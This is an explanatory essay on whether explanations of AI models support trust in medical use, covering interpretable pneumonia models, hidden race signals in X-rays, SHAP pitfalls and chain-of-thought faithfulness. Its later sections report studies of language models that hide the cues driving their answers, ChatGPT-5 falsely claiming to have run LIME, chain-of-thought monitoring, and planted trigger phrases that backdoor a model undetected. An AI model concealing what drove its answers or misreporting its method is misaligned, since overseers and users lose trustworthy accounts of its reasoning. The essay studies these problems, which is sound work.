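The rule surprised the researchers, so they asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 account of the project. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and these patients probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner. They got such good care that fewer of them died.

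Some invented numbers show why a correct prediction could still have killed people. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records will learn

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%,

but the decision to admit a patient depends on

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%.

A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send the asthma patients home and quadruple their risk. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this danger, because the held-out asthma patients had received intensive care too. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal it either if that hospital treated asthma patients the same way.

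The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks' predictions for asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

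Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where y is 1 if the patient died and g converts a probability to log odds. Each feature has its own curve fⱼ, and ten pairs of features have a joint term fᵢⱼ, so a doctor can inspect the whole model as a set of graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read.

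The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained these as well, but wanted to investigate further before removing them. The graphs that raised this suspicion could not show whether it was correct, because they contain no information about how doctors treated the patients.

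The asthma rule stood out because it was the opposite of what people expected. A chart of average absolute SHAP values would not have shown the problem, since it leaves out the direction of each factor's effect. A doctor who saw "asthma" on such a chart would have taken it as a sign that the model was sensible.

Correcting the model also requires judgement beyond the data. Setting the asthma term to zero would give these patients the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, although the doctors believed asthma raised the risk. A positive weight would be better, but the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so an expert would have to guess its size.

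Whether asthma is an acceptable reason for predicting a low risk depends on what the prediction is for. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use, such as a health insurer's forecasts, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer would not need the correction because it wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

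### A familiar region with unwanted information

An expert may also approve of a factor because it is familiar, without knowing what information the model gets from it. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or White. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same collections as the training data, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on those from other collections.

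The researchers define race as a social, political and legal category, so it was not obvious what the networks could be detecting. They tested whether known differences between the groups would be enough to predict race without the image:

| Information available | Best AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | Above 0.95 |

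They also failed to find a part of the image that the predictions depended on. The networks did better on images without the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on the whole image. Covering the regions that heatmaps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. With only the top middle square, it was still 0.88.

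These networks were trained to predict race, but reviewers are more likely to judge a model that detects disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal parameters fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The new layer achieved an AUC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. The network's internal activity therefore contained information about race, even though the network had not been trained to predict it.

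This does not show that the network's disease predictions depended on race. Gichoya and colleagues say that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", which goes further than their experiments show. They acknowledge that their study did not establish new disparities. The evidence of unequal performance comes from other research, in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients.

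A heatmap would do little to show whether a disease model uses race, because it shows where the model found information but not what the information was. Suppose two models each add 0.3 to a patient's predicted risk because of something in the lungs. In one, the whole 0.3 comes from an opacity. In the other, 0.2 comes from the opacity and 0.1 from a faint texture in the same pixels that correlates with race. A faithful heatmap would give the lungs 0.3 in both cases. A radiologist would approve of both models, and looking harder at the X-ray wouldn't help her if she can't see the texture.

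It is unclear how widely the finding about race applies. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly to other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from known confounders. In the chest X-ray study, a model that Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. This might mean that disease contributed more than their other tests suggested, or only that the balanced dataset was smaller. Either way, the problem with heatmaps remains, because it arises whenever the model can detect information in the lungs that the radiologist can't.

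### An unfamiliar signal that predicts pain

Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject a useful signal because they don't recognise it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) presents a case study of an algorithm that researchers developed to remedy a disparity in how doctors assess knee pain. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee tend to report more pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses something inside the knee. Doctors developed the standard grading scale decades ago in white British populations.

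The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, not the grade that a radiologist would give. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much of this gap remained when the researchers compared patients with equally severe X-rays:

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap | Share of gap explained |
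| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Standard grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10% for the standard grade. The grade and the other features that radiologists usually record accounted for only 73% of the variation in the network's score, so the network was probably using something else as well. The researchers couldn't identify it, even with heatmaps. A reviewer who accepted only recognised signs of osteoarthritis would have had grounds to reject the network.

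Tests of the predictions gave reason to take the signal seriously. Even within racial groups, the network's score predicted pain better than the standard grade did, so the network was not simply detecting race. The score also helped predict later pain. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up visits.

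All of these patients came from one research programme, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* (2024) offers some indirect support. Its X-ray model predicted pain slightly better than its MRI model, and the researchers suggest that the link between X-rays and pain may be underestimated.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) discusses the findings on race and knee pain together, as examples of the unexpected things neural networks can learn from images. To a reviewer, the knee model's heatmaps would look much like those of a chest X-ray model that used race. Both sets would highlight the part of the body she expected, but she couldn't name what either model was responding to there. She would want to keep one signal and remove the other, but she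 couldn't tell from the heatmaps which was which.

Experts' usual categories can also discard useful information about familiar factors. For the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided measurements such as age into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their readable model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. This loss is small, but about as large as the readable model's advantage over the random forest.

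### Mistaking an attribution for a cause

An expert who recognises a factor may still misunderstand what its weight means. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article by CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that identifies a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure listed as the main factor. This explanation shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading, but a clinician will naturally conclude, perhaps correctly, that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure.

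CHAI also describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing cancer, although the explanation highlighted the patient's eyeball. Nobody would conclude that the eyeball had caused the tumour, but it is easier to mistake blood pressure for a cause because a causal link is medically plausible.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) analyse this mistake in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, using the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing, predicting and explaining. A description summarises patterns in data, such as which characteristics are more common among women with breast cancer. A prediction estimates the risk for a new patient. An explanation, in this sense, identifies causes, so we can use it to work out what would happen if the patient stopped smoking. They argue that explainable AI mostly provides descriptions. A model trained to predict learns associations,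 so a faithful account of the model describes those associations, even if the model is simple enough to read directly.

They demonstrate the difference with simulated patients, whose diseases follow causal rules that the researchers wrote themselves. They trained a model on 20,000 patients to predict kidney disease from four features. It had an AUC of 0.80 on another 100,000 patients, and its predicted risks were well calibrated. But its SHAP values look odd beside the rules:

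| Feature | True role in the simulation | SHAP result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease | Most important feature; raises predicted risk |
| Hypertension | Directly raises risk | Much more important than smoking |
| Age | Directly raises risk | Older age lowers predicted risk |
| Smoking | Raises risk by causing hypertension | Least important feature |

Insulin ranked first because the features did not include diabetes, which causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Anyone who took the SHAP result as medical advice might tell patients to stop taking insulin, which would not protect their kidneys and would probably make them sicker. Smoking ranked last because it adds little to the prediction once the model has the patient's hypertension status.

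The result for age arises because all the patients were in hospital. In a hypothetical population, 50 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Everyone with the disease goes to hospital, and so do 50 younger and 300 older people who don't have it but are ill for other reasons. In hospital, 50 of the 100 younger patients have kidney disease (50%), compared with 100 of the 400 older ones (25%). Older people are therefore twice as likely as younger people to have the disease in the population, but half as likely in the hospital.

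A kidney specialist might well object to the results for insulin, age and smoking, even though this model would work well for the hospital patients it was built for. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations can be a poor way to judge face validity (whether a model looks right to an expert). The asthma project did find a real danger because a rule looked wrong, but the rule's odd appearance only gave the researchers a reason to ask the doctors about it. To recognise the danger, they also had to know how hospitals treated asthma patients and how the project intended to use the predictions. Investigating the age result in the same way would give a reason to keep the feature, as long as the model was used only in similar hospitals.

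Neither Carriero and colleagues nor CHAI measured how often clinicians mistake attributions for causes. CHAI thinks clinicians are used to subtle distinctions and can judge for themselves how useful explanations are once they understand this danger.

### What "acceptable" can mean

Experts may also disagree about a factor because they mean different things by "acceptable". A factor might be acceptable because it causes the outcome, because it is a stable predictor wherever the model will be used, because practitioners customarily rely on it, or because law and ethics permit its use. The factors in this section meet some of these standards and fail others:

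| Factor | Causal? | Stable predictor? | Customary? | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma as a sign of low pneumonia risk | No; doctors think it raises risk | Only while asthma patients get extra care | No; doctors expect the opposite | For forecasting deaths, but not for sending patients home |
| Insulin as a sign of kidney disease | No, in the simulation | While doctors prescribe it to the same kinds of patient | Perhaps, as a sign of diabetes | Probably |
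| Unnamed features of a knee X-ray | Unknown | On held-out patients from one programme | No | Probably |
| Race inferred from a chest X-ray | Not as biology | Unknown | No | Often not |

The argument that good reasons make a model trustworthy depends on the factors being stable predictors. But an expert who says that a model's factors seem reasonable is probably judging whether they are customary. She might also be judging whether they are causes, but in the comparisons described earlier, models restricted to causal features did no better in new places.

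Even a stable predictor can stop working when people act on it. The asthma pattern might hold at every hospital as long as doctors keep sending asthma patients to intensive care. If hospitals sent these patients home because of the model's predictions, more of them would die and the pattern would disappear.

A factor may be forbidden however well it predicts. A law might bar lenders from considering marital status, for example. If the data is in a table, a developer can easily delete that column, although other columns may still reveal the same information. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the information about race in medical images, so they think it may be impossible to remove. They recommend recording patients' race in imaging datasets so that researchers can check whether a model performs worse for some groups. A rule against using race in predictions should therefore still allow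 researchers to use it to test models.

Experts can also disagree about what they are looking at, before they consider whether a model should use it. To diagnose leukaemia, haematologists count blasts, which are immature blood cells, in samples of bone marrow. De Marchi and colleagues report that different observers' counts agree only moderately, with a κ of about 0.5. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

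κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two observers each judged half of the samples to be above some threshold, they would agree on 50% of samples by chance. A κ of 0.5 would then mean that they agreed on 75% and disagreed on one sample in four. Under one current classification, blast counts of 10% and 20% separate different diagnoses, so a disagreement near either threshold can change a patient's treatment.

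If haematologists disagree this much about which cells are blasts, they may also disagree about whether a model has highlighted the right cells. A developer who consults only one expert won't discover such disagreement, so it would be better to ask several experts to judge each factor independently before they see the model's weights. The developer should also tell them what the predictions are for and ask whether they expect each factor to raise or lower the prediction, because the purpose and the direction both mattered in judging the asthma rule.

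## Do the written reasons of language models support trust?

A language model can give its reasons in sentences. If a doctor asks it for a diagnosis, it may go through the symptoms, rule out some diseases and settle on one, much as a colleague would. The doctor can then judge a whole argument instead of a ranking of factors.

Researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they answer. Software computes SHAP values by running the model on altered inputs, whereas the model generates its chain of thought itself, in the same way as any other text. That process doesn't guarantee that the text describes how the model reached its answer. But unlike a SHAP value, which plays no part in the prediction it explains, the text can help produce the answer, because it becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

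Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a case where a model's explanation differed from its computation. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up a memorised table, with an entry for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and a teacher would accept the explanation, but the explanation left out the lookup.

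Many researchers rely on models' written reasons anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning.

### Adding a cue that should not matter

The standard test of written reasons resembles planting a tag on an X-ray. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then add a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and ask again. If the answer switches to C, they infer that the cue influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. The result is

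acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position for new questions, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the position in their explanations. Instead, the models gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

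In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not take a thorough-looking explanation as a sign that the model had disclosed the cue.

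### Results for newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose developers publish their parameters, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues. Two automated methods judged the reasoning. One used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other accepted any chain that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. These are the results for the five cues that consisted of text:

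| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged (Claude judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
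| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% with the Claude judge, and bigger models did not do consistently better.

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the rate of acknowledgement depended heavily on what counted as acknowledgement. Nearly all of the chains passed the keyword method, but the Claude judge classified only about half as depending on the professor. A chain might mention her opinion and contain a statement that the model will solve the problem independently, followed by an argument for her answer. A reader would learn that the cue was present but not that it had determined the answer.

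Some of the switches may also have been accidents, because small changes to a prompt can change an answer for no clear reason. The sixth cue only moved the target answer to position A, and 186 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches after "you chose this answer before" were accidents too, and none of those chains mentioned the cue, the acknowledgement rate for the real switches would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, which is still poor.

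On tests of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in another study that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the cues in the new study were more explicit, that its judge was more generous, and that the model may have changed. A further study that Young cites found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reviewer therefore can't use how often a model acknowledges one cue to estimate how often it will acknowledge another, let alone a spurious feature in medical records.

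Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. That seems too strong, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. But someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

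The test works less well on models that ignore the cues. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the cues much less often than earlier models, which left fewer switched answers to examine. Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which models answered "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?", and gave reasoning for each answer. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and something other than the facts probably determined both answers.

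### Four criteria for faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that a chain of thought should meet to count as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the stated reasoning and not from some other factor that the reasoning merely justifies afterwards.
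- Completeness: the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately. Soundness still matters to a reviewer because it is the only one of the four that she can properly assess by reading. She can see whether an argument for pneumonia is medically sound, but to find out whether the answer depended on that argument, someone has to change the argument or the question and run the model again.

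Reading a chain of thought sometimes exposes a problem. In one of their examples, the chain gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Some of the calculation must have happened outside the text. An attentive reader could notice this inconsistency, but not a shortcut that left the written argument consistent.

Barez and colleagues also consider the view that an unfaithful argument can still be useful. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook argument, and if it is sound, she has a good reason to accept this diagnosis. But the argument gives her much less reason to trust the model with the next patient, whose case may resemble a misleading one in the training data. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that such explanations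 could hide systematic errors.

### Is a missing cue proof of unfaithful reasoning?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the cue test doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network performs many calculations at once, and a few sentences can't include them all. In their own cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. They then applied other tests to the failed chains, including one that replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed for more than 20% of the failed chains, and in one for 60%, so those chains had influenced the answer even though they didn't mention the cue.

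They also generated many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the cue. If *c* of *n* chains mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For one model and the professor cue, it reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models had left something out for lack of space. But this chance can never fall as *k* grows, and if each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would already give 89%. A doctor normally reads one chain. For the cues in metadata or in marks beside the options, extra chains made little difference in the small models.

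Their third test separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Write *x* for the question, *x*ₕ for the question with the cue, *c* and *c*ₕ for the chains that the model wrote for each, and *p* for the probability of the answer the cue suggests. Then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, they remove the cue from the question but keep the chain that the model wrote when the cue was there. If the suggested answer has a probability of 10% with the chain written without the cue and 35% with the cue-influenced one, the change of chain alone has raised it by 25 points. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models, even for chains that the automated judge had marked as not mentioning the professor. That judge was unreliable, finding only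 31% of the chains that did mention the cue, but the results of their other two tests on the failed chains held up when they kept only chains with no cue words.

These results show that a chain can affect the answer without naming the cue, but they are little help to someone looking for a spurious feature. When the professor influences a chain that doesn't mention her, the reader sees a slanted argument but not the cause of the slant. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, such a chain can satisfy causal relevance and still fail completeness.

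### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

The case for written reasoning is stronger on hard tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether an incomplete chain of thought can still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares the text to a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or remembering intermediate results. It tested models on questions they could not answer without a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use.

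*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, reports that written reasoning affects the answer more on problems that require heavy computation and in models trained specifically to reason. On easier problems, the reasoning may have little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled.

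However, a spurious feature is usually easy to use. A model can associate a hospital's name with pneumonia, or prefer the answer that a professor suggests, without writing out its reasoning. METR's result is therefore least reassuring about the simple shortcuts that a medical reviewer most wants to rule out. She also cannot judge from her own effort whether the model needed its written steps, since it might need none for a diagnosis that takes her an hour.

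### Do readers notice flawed reasoning?

Readers often miss a flaw even when it is in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one illustrated scenario, with a model's verdict on whether someone's behaviour in it was morally acceptable and the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and edited the rest to remove a step, add a contradiction or insert an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

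| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were less likely to report an error if they agreed with the verdict (a correlation of −0.29) or trusted the system (−0.45). Among those who were shown flawed reasoning, people who noticed the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

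Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would people lowering their ratings after spotting a mistake, especially since the question about errors came first. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement makes people pay less attention.

The effect of tone is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned tone at random. When they reworded the reasoning with phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 50.4% for cautious wording, but trust hardly changed.

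Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and a chain that leaves out a decisive cue has a similar gap. But Park and colleagues' readers could at least compare the text with the picture and the scenario. If a model has picked up a bias in training, its reader has nothing to compare the text with, and the argument itself may be sound.

### Asking a model to score its own factors

A user can also ask a language model for an attribution instead of an argument. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared such self-explanations with post-hoc methods, the family that includes LIME and SHAP. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether two shop listings are for the same camera. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets.

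They removed the features that each explanation scored highest, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. If the scores are faithful, performance should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. When the features were whole fields, such as a title or price, the area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for the self-explanations and below 0.1 for the post-hoc methods, which did not include SHAP.

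The test somewhat favours the post-hoc methods, because they find important features the same way the test scores them, by changing the input and watching the output. But a reviewer who wants to know what the answer depends on needs to know how it responds to those changes. The self-explanations had another weakness that doesn't depend on this test, since Claude and Llama often ranked the fields quite differently when the researchers changed the style of the prompt.

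Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described different methods for different records. None of the models had carried out such a procedure, so a user who believed ChatGPT-5's account would have trusted its unfaithful scores because of an unfaithful explanation of how it produced them.

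Self-explanations take far less computation than post-hoc methods, because the model produces one along with its answer, while a post-hoc method may have to run the model many times. The researchers therefore built a hybrid called ELLMER, which collects the features that a model lists under several prompts and then runs a post-hoc method on only those features. Its explanations were nearly as faithful as those from the full post-hoc methods and took much less computation.

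## What supports trust better than a plausible explanation?

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, although nobody can fully explain why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like this to argue that explainability is less important in medical AI than many people think. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, an article on fairness in medical AI, London thinks that accuracy, backed by empirical evidence, matters most.

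The history of breast cancer surgery supports him. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and experts accepted it, but clinical trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a similar idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing a program's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor can therefore trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable program even if nobody can follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data,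 tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't give this assurance on their own. The explanation of a black box usually comes from a second program, which the doctor understands no better than the first. If a heatmap persuades her that a model relied on the shape of a mole, she still needs a reason to believe the heatmap. This is a good argument against accepting an explanation without checking it. But by their own standard, the second program needs a good record rather than transparency, and researchers can test it on models whose reasons they already know. SHAP and heatmaps had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

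A process can also be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, a program that advises on cancer treatment, differed in reliability between hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. The comparison with lithium is weak here because lithium acts on the patient's body, and people's bodies are much the same in Bordeaux and Toulouse. A model may depend on something about the hospital that all of its test patients share.

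Some people want explanations for reasons other than checking whether a model works. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do. If a program predicts that a premature baby will develop an infection, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of their arguments are compelling but that there are still reasons for fear. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who can't explain their decisions give patients less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI is reliable. He would allow black boxes only for patients in dire situations or where the doctor can confirm the result independently. These are claims about what doctors owe their patients,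 and they don't make an explanation better evidence that a model works.

### Two models with identical test results

Testing a model on more data of the same kind won't always reveal what is wrong with it. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can score the same on every performance measure before use and still differ greatly in use, a result they call a separation theorem.

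The proof starts with a sound model, which gives each X-ray *x* a score s(x). A second model is the same except for a weight W on one extra feature, v. In the hospital example, v could be 1 if the X-ray has a particular hospital's tag and 0 otherwise:

s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x).

Suppose no X-ray in the test data has this tag. Then v is always 0, the extra term disappears, and the two models give every test X-ray the same score. They must therefore match on accuracy, calibration and any other measure that depends only on the test inputs, the correct answers and the predictions.

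Then a hospital that uses the tag starts using the second model, and every score there rises by W. With W = 8 and the standard logistic formula for turning scores into probabilities, a patient whose score should be −2 gets a score of 6:

| Model | Predicted risk without the tag | Predicted risk with the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 12% | 12% |
| With the extra weight | 12% | 99.8% |

According to the theorem, for any accuracy gap below 50 percentage points, some pair of models has identical test results but differs in accuracy by at least that much in use. Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on artificial data with W = 8. The two models made identical predictions on the test data, but accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 when the hidden feature became active.

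A feature that is rare in the test data affects test results almost as little as one that is absent. If 1% of the test X-rays have the tag, the two models can disagree only on those, so their accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point. Shakhovska and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in test results shrinks towards zero as the feature varies less.

The conclusion is hard to dispute, because data in which a feature never varies contain no information about how a model responds to it. Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that real models usually have such hidden weights. Ordinary training would be unlikely to put a large weight on a feature that is also absent from the training data. The danger is greater if the tag is in the training data but rare or absent in the test data, or if somebody plants it deliberately.

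### What a reviewer needs besides test results

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires certifying its explanations as well as its predictions. They don't mean explanations in the form of a SHAP chart. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline average. If the tag has a weight of 8 but is absent from both the patient's X-ray and the baseline, its SHAP value is 8 × (0 − 0) = 0.

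This also holds for nonlinear models. Interventional SHAP runs a model only on mixtures of the patient's values and baseline values. If none of these mixtures includes the tag, the extra term is 0 in every run, so the two models get identical SHAP values for every feature. A reviewer who approved the sound model because of its chart would have to approve the other too. She would see the problem only if she explained an X-ray that had the tag, where the tag's SHAP value would be 8 × (1 − 0) = 8.

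The proof relies instead on the gradient, which equals W for the extra feature even when v is 0. A small change to the model would make this check fail too. If the extra term is 2W · max(0, v − ½), it still equals 0 without the tag and W with it, but it is flat around v = 0, so its gradient there is also 0. The gradients of the two models would then agree on every test X-ray.

Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained to predict how widely people would forward a message. When they planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of one class's training messages, the model misclassified 99% of the other class's messages that contained the phrase. A model trained without the planted phrase misclassified 39% of such messages, probably including some it would have got wrong even if they hadn't contained the phrase. Performance on ordinary messages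 barely changed. Attributions from Integrated Gradients didn't reveal the trigger either, because the researchers computed them on messages that didn't contain it, a limitation they acknowledge.

Their best evidence for checking explanations comes from a simpler, linear model that predicted whether messages on the app Telegram would be among the most forwarded. They planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the heavily forwarded training messages. With the strongest attack, the model labelled 88% of little-forwarded messages containing the cue as heavily forwarded, compared with 28% without the attack. Validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the validation messages contained the cue in the same pattern, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

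They measured how much the model's reasons changed by comparing its attributions across all features with those of a clean reference model. On a scale where 0 means no change, the difference rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack became stronger, and it correlated with the attack's success (0.79). But 0.18 is within the limit of 0.20 they use elsewhere in the paper, so the poisoned model would have passed. An unpoisoned model trained on only 300 messages had a difference of 0.33 and would have failed. The individual features were more useful than the overall figure. Half of the 20 features whose attributions had grown most were pieces of the cue, which a person comparing the two models could have noticed.

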